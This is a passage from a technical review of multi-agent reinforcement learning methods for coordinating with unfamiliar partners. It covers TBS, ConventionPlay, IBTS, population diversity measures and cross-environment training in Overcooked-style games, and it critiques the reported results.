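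During a game, TBS estimates which group the new partner resembles, using networks that predict a partner's next intention, such as taking an onion from the pile. One network is trained on all the training partners, and each of the others on a single group. TBS picks the group whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network so far, then plays that group's best response. It starts each game with a randomly chosen response because it has no history yet.

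Ni and colleagues tested this in seven kitchens with ten training partners and ten held-out ones. TBS matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when agents saw the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they saw only part of it. Removing either the grouping or the selection lowered the scores. In Counter Circuit, both TBS and the single best response improved as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more. This suggests that some of the levelling off in other population studies could come from the cooperator rather than the partners.

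The held-out partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, self-play with randomly varied rewards, so the test doesn't show how well TBS performs with a partner whose style fits none of its groups. With such a partner, TBS still has to choose one of its existing responses.

### Estimating what a partner can do

In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) represent a partner as a list of things it can or cannot do, such as chopping vegetables or delivering dishes. They aim for this information to remain useful when the task changes. Their method, CE-CM, needs no training population.

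After each task, CE-CM draws 500 possible lists of capabilities and plans how the team would have done the task under each. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If a capability appears in more than half of the lists kept from this task and earlier ones, CE-CM assumes the partner has it and plans the next task accordingly.

The capability estimates were almost perfect after five tasks in a simulated household with 20 capabilities, but they were wrong for 18–20% of the capabilities in a version of Overcooked with ten. CE-CM assigned simulated partners fewer impossible actions in Overcooked. But knowing which jobs a partner can do isn't enough to predict which one it will choose, and for two of the three types of partner, the share of CE-CM's actions that the partner had to correct hardly changed.

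People also rarely followed the single plan that CE-CM predicted, so a second version compares each game with up to 50 plans for every list of capabilities. Tisnikar and colleagues tested both versions on recordings of 225 games played by 15 people, whose available actions the team had restricted in one of three ways.

| Restriction on the person | Capabilities wrong, one plan | Capabilities wrong, many plans |
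|---|---|---|
| Cannot handle vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Cannot cut or deliver | 75% | 39% |
| Cannot handle plates or deliver | 46% | 27% |

The second version was clearly better, but its accuracy was still poor. The first and third restrictions each remove three of the ten capabilities, so assuming that the person could do everything would be wrong about 30% of them. The estimates made from human play were hardly more accurate than that.

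### ConventionPlay

TBS and most population methods train the cooperator to follow its partner. ConventionPlay, which Sriraman and colleagues developed, also trains it to lead when the partner can follow. The method has three stages:

1. Train fixed partners by self-play from different seeds, and use their cross-play returns to group them by convention.
2. Train adaptive partners, each as a best response to policies from some of the conventions (at least two, but never all).
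3. Train the cooperator with the fixed and adaptive partners together.

The adaptive partners give the cooperator a reason to experiment. Suppose the partner is following a convention that scores 0.5 points per round, and with probability q it could also follow one that scores 1. The cooperator tries the better convention for one round and scores nothing. If the partner can follow the better convention, it switches in the next round and keeps following it. With n rounds left, the attempt raises the expected total score if q > 1/(n − 1). With nine rounds left, a probability above 1/8 is enough. A cooperator that has trained only with fixed partners has never seen such an attempt succeed, so it has no reason to make one.

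Grouping partners by convention also helps when self-play finds some conventions far more often than others. Sriraman and colleagues built a lever game in which one convention had six compatible levers and two others had one each. Self-play mostly found the large one. When they drew a convention first and then a partner from it, the cooperator's return rose by about 40%. The test partners were spread evenly over the conventions, which favors this method. Real partners, like self-play, may favor whichever convention is easiest to find.

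The main experiments used three games:

- In the repeated lever game, two agents have 20 rounds to coordinate on one of eight levers.
- In Point-Mass Rendezvous, they have to meet at one of six landmarks.
- In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five manufacturing routes. Only one agent can hold the object at a time, and changing tools takes time, so one agent should prepare the next tool while the other works.

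Sriraman and colleagues compared ConventionPlay with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, LIPO, two versions of CoMeDi, and two versions of SyKLRBR. SyKLRBR also trains with adaptive partners, but those partners learn from all the conventions. The next table covers the game versions in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of each game's reward range. Even a perfect cooperator would score below 100, because many partners cannot follow the best convention.

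| Game | Test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | Best other method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated levers | Fixed | 37.4 | 37.4 (SyKLRBR) | 36.6 |
| Repeated levers | Adaptive, trained | 24.0 | 48.1 (CoMeDi) | 52.6 |
| Repeated levers | Adaptive, hand-written | 14.9 | 15.9 (SyKLRBR) | 17.2 |
| Rendezvous | Fixed | 56.5 | 54.3 (SyKLRBR) | 60.6 |
| Rendezvous | Adaptive, trained | 53.7 | 53.1 (SyKLRBR) | 66.1 |
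| Rendezvous | Adaptive, hand-written | 27.9 | 27.5 (SyKLRBR) | 36.6 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.3 (SyKLRBR) | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive, trained | 14.5 | 8.9 (CoMeDi) | 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive, hand-written | 24.8 | 23.4 (CoMeDi) | 58.6 |

ConventionPlay scored highest with adaptive partners in every game, and by a wide margin in Task-Relay. The trained test partners came from the same procedure as its adaptive training partners, which gives it an advantage, so the hand-written partners are a better test. In the lever game, a hand-written partner keeps pulling its usual lever until it sees the cooperator pull one particular other lever, then switches to that lever. ConventionPlay's lead with hand-written partners was large in two games but small in the lever game, where it achieved only about half the score possible with them.

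ConventionPlay can help even when no convention is better than another. In the lever game with equal values, it scored 85.5 with trained adaptive partners, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 65.9 despite having copied fixed partners almost perfectly. In Task-Relay with equal values, one version of SyKLRBR fell from 87.6 with fixed partners to 8.6 with adaptive ones. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the failures in Task-Relay to a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit, much like two agents that keep copying each other's levers. The deadlock isn't inevitable, since Fictitious Co-Play scored 82.7 there, about the same as ConventionPlay's 83.2.

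Trying other conventions lowers the score when the partner cannot change. With a partner fixed on the least valuable lever, ConventionPlay experimented for three to six rounds, while most other methods adapted within one to three. Sriraman and colleagues report a loss of up to 5% with fixed partners. In one version of Task-Relay, however, ConventionPlay scored 74.3, about 9% below SyKLRBR's 81.3.

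The method also depends on finding the right groups. The table gives results for a version that clusters partners with similar cross-play returns. A version that groups them by factorising the cross-play matrix scored 32.4 with trained adaptive partners in Task-Relay, compared with 53.7 for the clustering version. In both versions, the designers supplied the number of conventions, which was at most eight. Sriraman and colleagues did not test ConventionPlay with people, who might adapt more slowly than its training partners or find the experiments confusing.

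### Rewarding the cooperator for steering its team

In ConventionPlay, the cooperator learns to steer because steering increases its reward from the task. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) adds explicit rewards for steering, partly because the first reward in a long task may come too late to show which actions helped. Its method, influence-based team steering (IBTS), first trains a varied pool of teams. Each agent receives MEP's diversity bonus and another bonus when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely.

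A second network then learns to recognise which of these teams a game resembles. If pₜ(m) is the estimated probability of team m at time t, and S(m) is that team's past performance on a scale from 0 to 1, the current game gets the score

Qₜ = Σₘ pₜ(m) S(m)

The cooperator earns a bonus whenever this score rises over the next few steps. Suppose a weak team has S = 0.2 and a strong one has S = 1. If the game goes from 20% like the strong team to 70%, with the rest like the weak team, Q rises from 0.36 to 0.76 and the bonus is based on the difference, 0.40. The bonus is never negative, so in principle the cooperator could earn it repeatedly by letting the teamwork get worse and then improving it again.

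Sheng and Paleja tested IBTS in kitchens for two and three cooks. With simulated partners, its clearest advantage was in Pipeline, where agents must pass onions along a chain before they receive any reward. With two agents, IBTS scored 231.7 there and MEP scored 198.8. Ordinary self-play outscored IBTS, 800.9 to 775.7, in a two-agent kitchen where rewards were easy to find.

They then recruited 30 people. Ten played alone with a machine partner, and the other 20 played in pairs with one. IBTS scored significantly higher than both MEP and GAMMA in two of the six settings:

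| Setting | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

With only ten people or pairs per setting, the study could easily have missed smaller differences in the other four settings. It also compared complete methods, so the higher scores could come from the bonus for steering, the better pool of teams, or both. Participants still trusted the machine partners less than their human teammates, and people may not want a machine to steer them at all.

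## Whether a more diverse population gives a more robust agent

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play and argued that the main problem in training agents to work with people is producing a diverse set of training partners. Several other groups reached the same view around then. Ross Allen, who co-developed Any-Play, said in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article that "if you want to cooperate, you need to train in a diverse setting". Later comparisons make this less certain. In one, the population with the most varied behaviour produced the worst of five cooperators.

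### The coverage argument

The case for diversity is an argument about coverage. If a population contains a partner much like the stranger, and the cooperator has learned to play well with that partner, it should also play well with the stranger. A more varied population resembles more strangers, so it should produce a more robust cooperator. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The population covers the partners that the cooperator will meet later.
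2. The measure of diversity tracks differences that call for different responses.
3. The cooperator can learn those responses and select the right one during play.
4. The training partners are competent and plausible enough to be worth learning from.

If one of them fails, extra diversity can lower the score. Suppose each stranger follows one of ten equally common conventions, and the team earns 1 if the cooperator uses the right one and 0 otherwise. With a population that covers eight conventions, the cooperator has time to learn six and recognises each of those six 90% of the time, so it earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average. With a population that covers all ten, each partner gets less of the training time, so the cooperator learns only five. It also has more partners to tell apart and recognises each of those five 80% of the time, so it earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on average.

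### Covering the partners met later

There is fairly good evidence from small games that a more diverse population gives a more robust agent. In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with 15, 30 or 45 partners for the same total number of steps. Those that trained with more partners cooperated better with unseen ones, even though they spent less time with each training partner.

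The same study then sorted the partners by behaviour, trained an agent on the first 60 and tested it on the rest. In one game, each partner keeps repeating its own sequence of five actions, so the sorting kept some lever sequences out of training. The agent adapted less well to the test partners. Having 60 training partners did not make up for drawing them all from one part of the range. But a narrow population would have been fine if the test partners had come from the same narrow range, so the result doesn't show that variety is valuable in itself.

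A cooperator may also fail to learn a skill if few of its training partners require it. In Teiletche and colleagues' test of PopGen, the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations for Overcooked consisted mostly of cooks who fetched onions. Cooperators trained with them rarely had to fetch onions, and then failed to do so for held-out partners who needed help. More partners of the same kind would not have fixed this. With PopGen's partners, most of the benefit came from the first four distinct behaviours.

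The premise is much harder to check with people, because nobody has a complete list of the ways people play. Liang and colleagues argue that many cooperators do poorly with people because their simulated partners fail to cover human play. Their own gains from generative models fit this explanation, though a better cooperator can score higher with people for other reasons too.

### Games in which the partner matters little

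Coverage has little value if the choice of partner hardly affects the outcome. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of self-driving cars, which have to respond to other drivers much more at a roundabout than on a motorway. They propose to measure this before spending computing time on a population. Their Level of Influence is the average, over agents and partners, of

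KL( P(R | agent, partner) ‖ P(R | agent) )

where R is the agent's total reward. The first distribution is for a known partner, and the second is for a partner drawn at random. If an agent always earns 1 with half of its partners and 0 with the other half, its Level of Influence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it earns 1 or 0 equally often with every partner, the Level of Influence is 0, because knowing the partner does not help to predict the reward.

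Chen and colleagues tested the measure in games where two agents walk around a map, collect two kinds of resource and then confront each other. A payoff matrix and the resources they carry determine the reward. The researchers used four payoff matrices and four maps, and compared self-play with population play among three or five members. The table shows two of the games. The gain is how much higher the agent's reward was with a population of five than with self-play.

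| Map | Chicken, influence | Chicken, gain | Stag Hunt, influence | Stag Hunt, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.29 | 2.8 | 1.40 | 10.3 |
| Medium | 1.36 | 7.7 | 1.43 | 16.2 |
| Large | 1.44 | 9.9 | 1.42 | 10.5 |
| With obstacles | 1.23 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 3.9 |

Populations of three beat self-play in all 16 combinations of game and map, and populations of five beat populations of three in 12 of them. The correlation between influence and gain ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the four games. Each correlation is based on only four maps, so only the highest, in Chicken, would pass the usual significance test by itself. But all four are positive, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

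It is less clear what kind of robustness improved. The four test partners were checkpoints from one self-play run, so they differed in skill but probably shared most of their conventions. In two of the games, the players' interests also conflict. An agent can raise its own reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma by exploiting a trusting partner, which is not what designers of cooperative agents want.

Chen and colleagues also used the measure to decide which maps should get larger populations. With 120 million training steps to divide among the four maps, this allocation did significantly better than an equal division in three of the four games. But measuring the influence took another 30 million steps, which were not added to the total for the equal division. They report similar results with an estimate that takes 10 million steps.

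A high Level of Influence doesn't guarantee that varied training will help. A partner that ruins every game has a large effect on the reward, but the cooperator can't learn anything useful from it. ROTATE's regret measure avoids this problem.

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no clear benefit from varied teammates in the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC), a simulation in which observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. Their version has a team of two observers and two drones. With IPPO, each of the four learns separately alongside the same teammates. The alternative, Rotating Policy Training, gives each role three policies trained by different algorithms and picks one at random for every episode. At test time, a policy trained by an algorithm that neither method had used replaced one member of the team.

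| Training method | With familiar teammates | With one unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating Policy Training | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the difference of 45 points is not statistically significant because the standard deviations overlap, but this overlap is weak grounds for a conclusion either way. If the standard deviations describe single episodes, a difference of this size would become significant with a little over 100 episodes per method, although this ignores variation between training runs. Rotation also took three times as many training steps in total, because every role had three policies to train.

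The comparison within the IPPO row is more informative. IPPO's score did not fall when an unfamiliar agent joined the team, so there was no drop that a more diverse population could have prevented. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates who keep learning prevent an agent from relying on fixed habits. That cannot be the whole explanation, since self-play partners also keep learning and still settle on private conventions in Hanabi and Overcooked. The task may have fewer incompatible conventions, and three of the four team members were still familiar.

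### The most varied of five populations

*On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the link between measured diversity and robustness. It compares five partner populations in six Overcooked kitchens. Four came from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, TrajeDi and hidden-utility self-play (HSP), and the fifth came from a quality-diversity search.

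The search placed behaviours in a grid according to how many onions a cook picks up, how many dishes it picks up and how many ingredients it puts in pots. Each of these three features had ten intervals, so the grid had 1,000 cells to fill. Hedayatian and colleagues then trained a cooperator for each population with the same algorithm, using three random seeds, and tested it with unseen partners.

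They measured diversity in three ways. Skill variance is the variance of the teams' average returns. Event dispersion describes each team by how often it completes various subtasks, then calculates

V = log(λ₁ + ε) + … + log(λ₅ + ε)

where λ₁ to λ₅ are the variances along the five directions in which these counts vary most, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of 0. Joint dispersion does the same after adding the team's return to the list of counts. The table gives averages over the six kitchens, with the coordination score on a normalised scale.

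| Population | Coordination score | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Skill variance | Partner-swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 0.24 | 10.34 | 10.72 | 4.77 | −8.55 |
| HSP | 0.51 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 14.32 | 32.81 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.38 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 16.36 | 11.84 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 16.24 | 6.59 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 16.97 | 9.82 |

The quality-diversity population had by far the highest event dispersion, but its cooperator had the lowest coordination score of the five populations, less than half that of HSP's cooperator. Across the five, coordination score had a rank correlation of −0.4 with both event dispersion and joint dispersion, and 0.3 with skill variance.

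This is good evidence that spreading out subtask counts is not enough. It is much weaker evidence that more diversity is harmful, because the quality-diversity population differs from the others in several ways. To make the search manageable, Hedayatian and colleagues started from one pre-trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network, which turns an internal summary of the situation into a choice of action. All the partners therefore summarize a given situation in the same way, and they may share habits that subtask counts don't record, such as which way to walk around a counter.

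The population also varies little in skill. The other populations include checkpoints from different stages of training, and including them mattered a great deal in Strouse and colleagues' experiments. That difference alone could explain much of the quality-diversity cooperator's poor result.

With only five populations, one unusual case can also reverse the sign of a correlation. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation between event dispersion and coordination changes from −0.4 to 0.2, and the one between skill variance and coordination changes from 0.3 to −0.4. Neither set of correlations supports a general rule. Among the other four methods, HSP had the highest dispersion and the highest coordination score, which fits the coverage argument, but MEP came second in coordination with the lowest dispersion.

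A different measure of diversity would not necessarily settle the question. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measures the divergence between the actions of the two most similar members of a population. Its own population scored slightly higher than those of other methods in all five original kitchens, but about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's. This measure can detect duplicates, but a single pair of near-duplicates gives an otherwise varied population a low score. Like other action-based measures, it also counts trivial differences. Rahman and colleagues showed that measures based on cross-play returns can mislead too.

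### Swapping the partner halfway

Hedayatian and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in what the cooperator had learned. To check whether it was adapting to its partners, they changed the partner in the middle of an episode. If Jᵢᵢ is the return from a whole episode with partner i, and Jᵢⱼ is the return when partner j takes over for the second half, the cost of the swap is

Δᵢⱼ = Jᵢᵢ − Jᵢⱼ

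The partner-swap score in the table is the average of Δᵢⱼ over all pairs of training partners. A cooperator that has worked out its partner's habits will have the wrong expectations after a swap, so its return should fall. If a cooperator ignores its partner's habits, a swap can't make its expectations wrong in this way. Its return will still change when the new partner is better or worse than the old one, but these changes should roughly cancel out in the average.

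HSP had the highest score, 32.81, and the quality-diversity population had a negative score. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.7 with coordination. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population is useful if it helps the cooperator learn to model its partners, and that the quality-diversity cooperator may have settled on one way of playing with every partner. Ni and colleagues saw a single best response settle on one way of playing as the number of partners grew. On this reading, diversity didn't help because the cooperator could not use it.

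The explanation is plausible, but the correlation adds little support. Of the 120 possible orders of five populations, 14 give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so two unrelated rankings would have about a 12% chance of correlating that strongly. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation falls to 0.4. Both the partner-swap score and the coordination score could also reflect general competence, because a cooperator that earns more points can lose more points when disrupted.

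A negative score also doesn't necessarily mean that the cooperator ignores its partner. Suppose one partner only loads pots and another only serves. A cooperator that is slow at serving does badly if it spends the whole episode with the first partner. If the second takes over halfway, it can serve the soups that are already finished, so the swap improves the return even if the cooperator adapts to both partners. A population whose members do very different jobs would contain many such pairs.

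Retraining would be a better test. If a cooperator did well with the quality-diversity population after training for longer, or after being explicitly trained to identify its partner, the learning algorithm would be at fault. If it still failed, the partners would be the more likely cause. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest making partner modelling a training target but have not tried it.

### Specialists and overfitted partners

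Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, focus on the quality of the partners. They argue that a population needs specialists, each with a consistent way of playing. Their measures use some characteristic x of an episode. In their version of Overcooked, which has several recipes, x is the recipe that the team completes. For a population of partner pairs, they define

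diversity = H(x)

specialisation = −(average of H(x | pair) over all pairs)

where H is entropy. Diversity is high if the whole population completes many recipes about equally often. Specialisation is highest, at 0, if every pair always completes the same recipe.

If four pairs each cook a different one of four recipes, diversity is ln 4, or about 1.39, and specialisation is 0. If all four pairs choose recipes at random, diversity is still 1.39, but specialisation falls to −1.39. Their sum is the mutual information between the pair and the recipe, which is 1.39 in the first case and 0 in the second. The same calculation splits MEP's population entropy into disagreement and randomness, but here it is applied to what the team achieves. Different routes to the onion pile no longer count as diversity, but neither does the direction a cook takes around Coordination Ring, unless the designer includes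 it in x.

Specialist partners give the cooperator a reason to pay attention to its partner. If each partner makes only one dish, the cooperator has to find out which, whereas with partners that will cook anything, it can learn one recipe and stick to it. However, ConventionPlay's results suggest that some partners should be able to adapt.

Charakorn and colleagues also measure the partners' "overfitness". They pair the partners with an "oracle generalist", a reference agent that should be able to work with any reasonable partner, and subtract the success rate from 1. A cook that blocks the kitchen unless it receives a secret greeting would have high overfitness.

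They found that cross-play minimisation produces partners that are diverse and specialised but also overfitted. Mixed play, the safeguard used in CoMeDi, reduces the overfitting but may cause the partners to lose their specialisation. Both overfitting and the loss of specialisation made cooperators less robust. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* also notes that LIPO doesn't solve the problem of handshakes.

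To remedy the overfitting, Charakorn and colleagues propose SpecTRL, which trains a new partner alongside each overfitted one. The new partner receives only the task reward, so it learns to get the original to cooperate. In the plate-greeting example, the new partner would learn to give the greeting and then cook the same dish, but it would get no reward for blocking the kitchen. A second version of SpecTRL also trains the new partner to imitate the original, which makes the transfer more stable. It removed the overfitting while keeping the population diverse, and the resulting cooperators were more robust than those trained with the original partners.

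This experiment supports the fourth premise more directly than a comparison between unrelated methods could, because it starts with the same conventions and changes how the partners treat a newcomer. The designer must still choose a characteristic and supply a suitable reference agent.

### Partners that are hard to predict

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, vary how easy the partners are to predict. They argue that a cooperator trained only with predictable partners develops rigid habits, while one trained only with random partners learns to do everything alone. Their method trains an observer network to predict each partner's next action and, in one version, its next intention. A partner's predictability is

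σ = −(average of −ln p(actual action) − ln p(actual intention))

where p is the probability that the observer gave to what happened. Counting actions alone, a partner whose every action the observer expects with probability 0.9 scores about −0.11, and one that picks among six actions at random scores about −1.79.

The program saves partners during self-play training and groups them by predictability. When its store of 36 partners is full, it deletes the oldest one in the largest group. This maintains a range of predictability but tends to keep agents from later in training.

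When paired with a human proxy in two kitchens, the version that predicts both actions and intentions scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, TrajeDi, MEP and the method from *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*. It scored 277 in Asymmetric Advantages, where the best of the others scored 255, and 114 in Coordination Ring, where the best of the others scored 105. The version that predicts only actions scored 103 in Coordination Ring, slightly below two of the other methods.

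The advantage may have little to do with predictability. In the better version, only 5 of the 36 partners came from early in training, compared with 12 in Fictitious Co-Play, so the cooperator spent more time with competent partners. A fair test would keep the mix of skill constant and vary only predictability. Nguyen and colleagues did compare their population with one made up entirely of random partners and one made up entirely of experts. The cooperator trained with random partners did worst, and the one trained with experts did worse than theirs when it met random partners. Some weak partners are therefore useful, but these experiments don't show how many.

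### How test partners shape the verdict

The same cooperators can rank in a different order with different test partners. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs with self-play agents and with three hand-written cooks. With the self-play agents, MEP did better than both Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi in both kitchens. With the hand-written cooks, it had the lowest average of all:

| Hand-written partner | Fictitious Co-Play | TrajeDi | MEP | Predictability, actions only |
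|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads pots and delivers soup | 311 | 286 | 333 | 333 |
| Only delivers soup | 307 | 346 | 217 | 346 |
| Puts onions everywhere | 215 | 253 | 230 | 248 |
| Average | 278 | 295 | 260 | 309 |

MEP tied for the best score with the first cook and had the worst score with the second. If only the first had been used, MEP would have seemed to be one of the most robust methods. Averaging over three such cooks is also an arbitrary choice, because it assumes that an unfamiliar partner is as likely to scatter onions around the kitchen as to cook properly.

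Standard test partners make studies easier to compare, but they can also favour one method. Hedayatian and colleagues used ZSC-Eval, a benchmark from 2024. ZSC-Eval produces its test partners by rewarding agents for random combinations of events, much as HSP does, and then keeping the subset of agents that differ most from one another. HSP therefore trained with partners broadly similar to those in the test, and this advantage could easily explain its lead over MEP, 0.51 to 0.47. The low score of the quality-diversity population is harder to explain this way, because Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajeDi had no such advantage and still did much better.

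Choosing the most dissimilar test partners also changes what the average score measures, because rare behaviour counts as much as common behaviour. The result lies somewhere between average robustness with likely partners and worst-case robustness. A method could score higher on this benchmark while producing agents that perform worse with the people who will use them.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), based on the unit tests that programmers write for software. The designer thinks of an awkward partner or situation and checks whether the agent responds sensibly. One test might leave the partner standing still with a dish beside a finished soup, and check whether the agent finds another way to get the soup served. Knott and colleagues built a set of these tests for Overcooked-AI and found that they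 revealed effects of different training methods that mostly didn't show up in the average reward. Unit tests depend on someone thinking of the right cases, but a failed test identifies a specific weakness, which the average reward can't.

Some of these weaknesses come more from unfamiliar situations than from unfamiliar partners, and training with a varied population in a single kitchen gives the cooperator only limited practice with such situations. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) suggests that training in many environments may be much more effective than training with many partners.

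## Varying the environment as well as the partners

A cooperator may meet a new partner in a kitchen it knows, or a partner it knows in a new kitchen. A household robot would usually face both at once, because it would have to work with unfamiliar people in unfamiliar homes. To separate these cases, let J(a, b; m) be the expected return when policies a and b play together in layout m. There are then three ways to train a cooperator c:

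- Population training in a single layout m₀ maximises the average of J(c, p; m₀) over partners p.
- Self-play in many layouts maximises the average of J(c, c; m) over layouts m.
- Joint training maximises the average of J(c, p; m) over both partners and layouts.

Self-play in many layouts may help an agent work with unfamiliar partners. An agent that trains in one kitchen can memorise a sequence of moves that works only there. If the pots and onions change position between layouts, it has to learn what they are for. Agents from separate runs may then learn the same rules, because the rules come from the task rather than from one layout.

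Varying the lever game helps agents coordinate with strangers in some cases but not others. Suppose the ten levers get new values in every episode and both players can see them. Always pulling lever 4 is now usually a bad choice, so every training run should learn to pull the most valuable lever, and agents from different runs will coordinate. But if nine levers always tie for the highest value and only their positions change, one run may learn to pull the leftmost of the nine and another the rightmost. These two agents will never match, however many layouts they have seen.

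### More levels or more partners

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effects of layouts and partners separately. They used four games with automatically generated levels:

- In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples, which stop growing back once a patch is empty.
- In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their goals without colliding.
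- In Overcooked, two cooks make tomato soup.
- In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete.

They first trained agents by self-play on 1 to 10,000 levels, then tested each agent with copies of itself on 100 new levels. The table gives average rewards.

| Game | Trained on 1 level: same level | Trained on 1 level: new levels | Trained on 10,000 levels: same levels | Trained on 10,000 levels: new levels |
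|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 152.4 | 96.9 | 114.6 | 112.5 |
| Traffic Navigation | 65.5 | 6.3 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| Overcooked | 359.7 | 0.4 | 284.4 | 274.0 |
| Capture the Flag | 213.6 | 3.0 | 161.7 | 150.5 |

Agents trained on one level were almost useless on new levels in three of the four games, even with a familiar partner. Training on ten levels was still not enough in Overcooked, where agents scored 2.8 on new levels, compared with 103 for agents trained on 100 levels.

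Training on varied levels also seemed to help agents work with unfamiliar partners. When McKee and colleagues paired Overcooked agents from different training runs on a level that both had trained on, the best scores came from agents that had trained on 100 or 1,000 levels. Pairs generally did worse if one of the two had trained only on that level.

In a second experiment, they kept a single training level and varied the size of the population, whose members trained together. To measure diversity, they introduced expected action variation, which averages the following distance over pairs of agents i and j and over situations s:

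½ Σₐ |πᵢ(a | s) − πⱼ(a | s)|

The distance is 0 if two agents choose every action with the same probability, and 1 if they never choose the same action. McKee and colleagues describe it as the probability that two randomly chosen agents act differently in the same situation. This description is exact only if the agents don't randomise, since two agents that each choose between two actions by flipping a fair coin have a distance of 0 but act differently half the time.

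The next table compares self-play agents with agents trained in populations of eight. Both kinds were tested with agents from other training runs. Scores are average rewards, except in Capture the Flag, where they are Elo ratings calculated from match results.

| Game | Expected action variation, population of 8 | Score, self-play | Score, population of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.49 | 191.6 | 184.2 |
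| Traffic Navigation | 0.18 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Overcooked | 0.54 | 199.5 | 302.9 |
| Capture the Flag | 0.44 | 751 | 1,123 |

Expected action variation rose with population size in every game. Like System Neural Diversity, it averages over pairs, so the increase means that members of larger populations differed more from one another on average, perhaps because any two of them trained together less often.

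Larger populations helped in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, where adding a second member brought the largest single gain, but made no significant difference in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. HarvestPatch had nearly as much variation as Overcooked, so the amount of variation doesn't explain which games benefited. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot detect when different actions lead to the same outcome. They also trained every population on one level, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when partners and levels vary together.

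### One agent in many kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* makes the strongest case for varying only the environment. Its method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one agent by self-play across many generated layouts.

The first test of CEC was in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so each self-play run settles arbitrarily on which agent goes up and which goes down. CEC trains agents on random starting points and goals, never on the fixed version.

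Even so, CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 with each other in the fixed version, where 1 would mean earning the reward from the first step. An ideal partner that always knew which square to take would score 0.955, because walking there takes three steps. The difference equals arriving one or two steps late. CEC also scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained on the fixed version with a population of partners.

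For Overcooked, the generator starts with the walls of one of the five original kitchens. It places the pots, onions, plates and delivery points at random, ensures the cooks can complete the task, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. CEC did not train on the five original layouts, while the other methods trained directly on each of them. All methods trained for three billion steps.

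When agents from separate training runs of the same method played together in the original kitchens, CEC scored higher on average than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which trains an agent with a noisy copy of itself. In 100 other generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. Further training in one original kitchen raised CEC's score there but lowered it in the generated kitchens.

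The original kitchens were only partly new to CEC, because it had trained within the same walls. Agents from separate CEC runs might also have learned the same convention by chance, such as always walking clockwise. To check this, the researchers paired agents from different methods. In these pairings, CEC did about as well as the population method, which suggests that CEC can cooperate with unfamiliar agents but has no clear advantage over the population method.

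They then recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for Coordination Ring. CEC scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did (p < .001), but lower than E3T, which had trained in these kitchens. People still rated CEC as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable than the other methods, and collided with it less often. The researchers suggest that CEC sometimes loses points by getting out of people's way or adapting to a poor strategy.

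The study concludes that varying environments can be more effective than varying partners. The evidence for this is good when the comparison is with Fictitious Co-Play in these kitchens, but the study tested no other population methods, such as MEP or CoMeDi, which try to make partners more varied.

Combining the two kinds of variety did not work at first. Adding E3T's noisy partner to CEC lowered the average cross-play score in the original kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. The combined agent earned about half as much reward in training as CEC did in the same number of steps, so it may have needed a larger network or more training time. This result is consistent with the coverage argument, under which an agent can fail if it sees more variety than it can learn from.

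### Many kitchens and many partners

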